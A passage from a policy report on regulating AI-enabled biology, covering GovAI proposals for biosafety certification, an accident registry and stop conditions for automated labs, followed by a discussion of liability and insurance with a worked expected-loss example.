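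### Accidents among newcomers

GovAI thinks AI could draw hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories into biology. It counts them among "gray zone" actors, whose intentions are harmless or unclear but who work with dangerous materials at the edge of the usual rules or beyond them. A system designed to catch terrorists could overlook someone who wants to make a useful microbe but doesn't know how to contain it.

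GovAI cautiously forecasts that AI will create more of these actors, and people who know how to plan an experiment may still lack the equipment and skill to carry it out. But laboratory accidents already happen often in places with trained staff and safety committees, so newcomers without either would probably have at least as many per experiment. Most accidents would do limited harm, but more people attempting more ambitious work could eventually cause a serious one.

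GovAI suggests making biosafety certification a condition of access to the riskiest AI models and tools. A start-up that wanted to use a powerful virus-design model would first have to show that it could work safely, even if it had never applied for a federal grant. This would extend review to people not covered by American funding rules. It wouldn't affect anyone using a model they had already downloaded, and small groups would need an affordable way to get certified, or they might turn to open models.

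GovAI also wants a central registry of accidents and near misses involving AI-enabled biology. Local reports posted on hundreds of websites would be hard to compare, while a shared registry could show, for example, that the same design tool had given misleading results to several laboratories. The registry would probably need to accept anonymous reports, as Gillum's proposed agency would, to get information from people outside the formal system.

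GovAI proposes containment standards for self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. The standards would include conditions under which experiments must stop for a person to review them. One such condition could be an unexpected rise in a virus's growth, the kind of result that reached NIH two years late in the EcoHealth case. An automatic stop would be faster than an annual check if the designers chose the right measurements.

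### Liability and insurance

The courts and the insurance market could influence people whom no panel reviews. A company that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent one, whether or not it receives federal money. An insurer can charge careless laboratories more or refuse to cover them until they improve. GovAI also wants investors and funders to consider biosafety standards. In *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, Daniel Irowa-Omoregie and Jake Jordan (2026) of the Nuclear Threat Initiative urge biosecurity specialists, insurers and lawyers to work out how liability and insurance should apply in this field.

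Deciding who was at fault may be difficult because one company might supply the AI model, another make the DNA and a third run the experiment. The developer knows what the model can do, the researcher knows what the project is for, and the laboratory controls the experiment, but none of them sees everything. Contracts could settle some of this in advance by requiring each company to tell the next about known hazards. A record of a careful review could also help a company defend itself, but if the review identified a danger that the company then ignored, the record would be strong evidence against it. That could make some companies reluctant to put reviews in writing.

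People have begun to sue over harm from AI, though not yet over outbreaks. NTI cites a suit that partly blamed a chatbot for a teenager's death. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026, but a settlement sets no binding precedent for later cases. An outbreak would also raise harder questions, because it could start in one country and kill people in many others months after its source had become untraceable.

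Liability works best for accidents that a company could afford to pay for. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company worth $20 million could spend $1 million on better containment. The improvement would cut the chance of a $10 billion outbreak from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Society would gain an average of

$$0.0005 \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$5\text{ million},$$

so the spending is clearly worthwhile. But the company can't lose more than it owns, and its own expected loss falls by only

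$$0.0005 \times \$20\text{ million} = \$10{,}000.$$

The threat of a lawsuit alone wouldn't persuade the company to spend the money. If a laboratory were contaminated and cost $5 million to clean up, the company would bear the whole loss, so it would have a much better reason to be careful.

Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, because an insurer with more money at stake would demand better precautions. Governments would have to decide how much cover to require, and insurers have little experience of pricing rare pandemics. They would probably cap their payments, leaving the public to bear the worst losses. A legislature that required high-containment laboratories to carry insurance could at least use the policies to locate them. An independent developer who publishes a model from home would still be hard to reach, since that person may have no insurance, few assets and no idea who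 has downloaded it.
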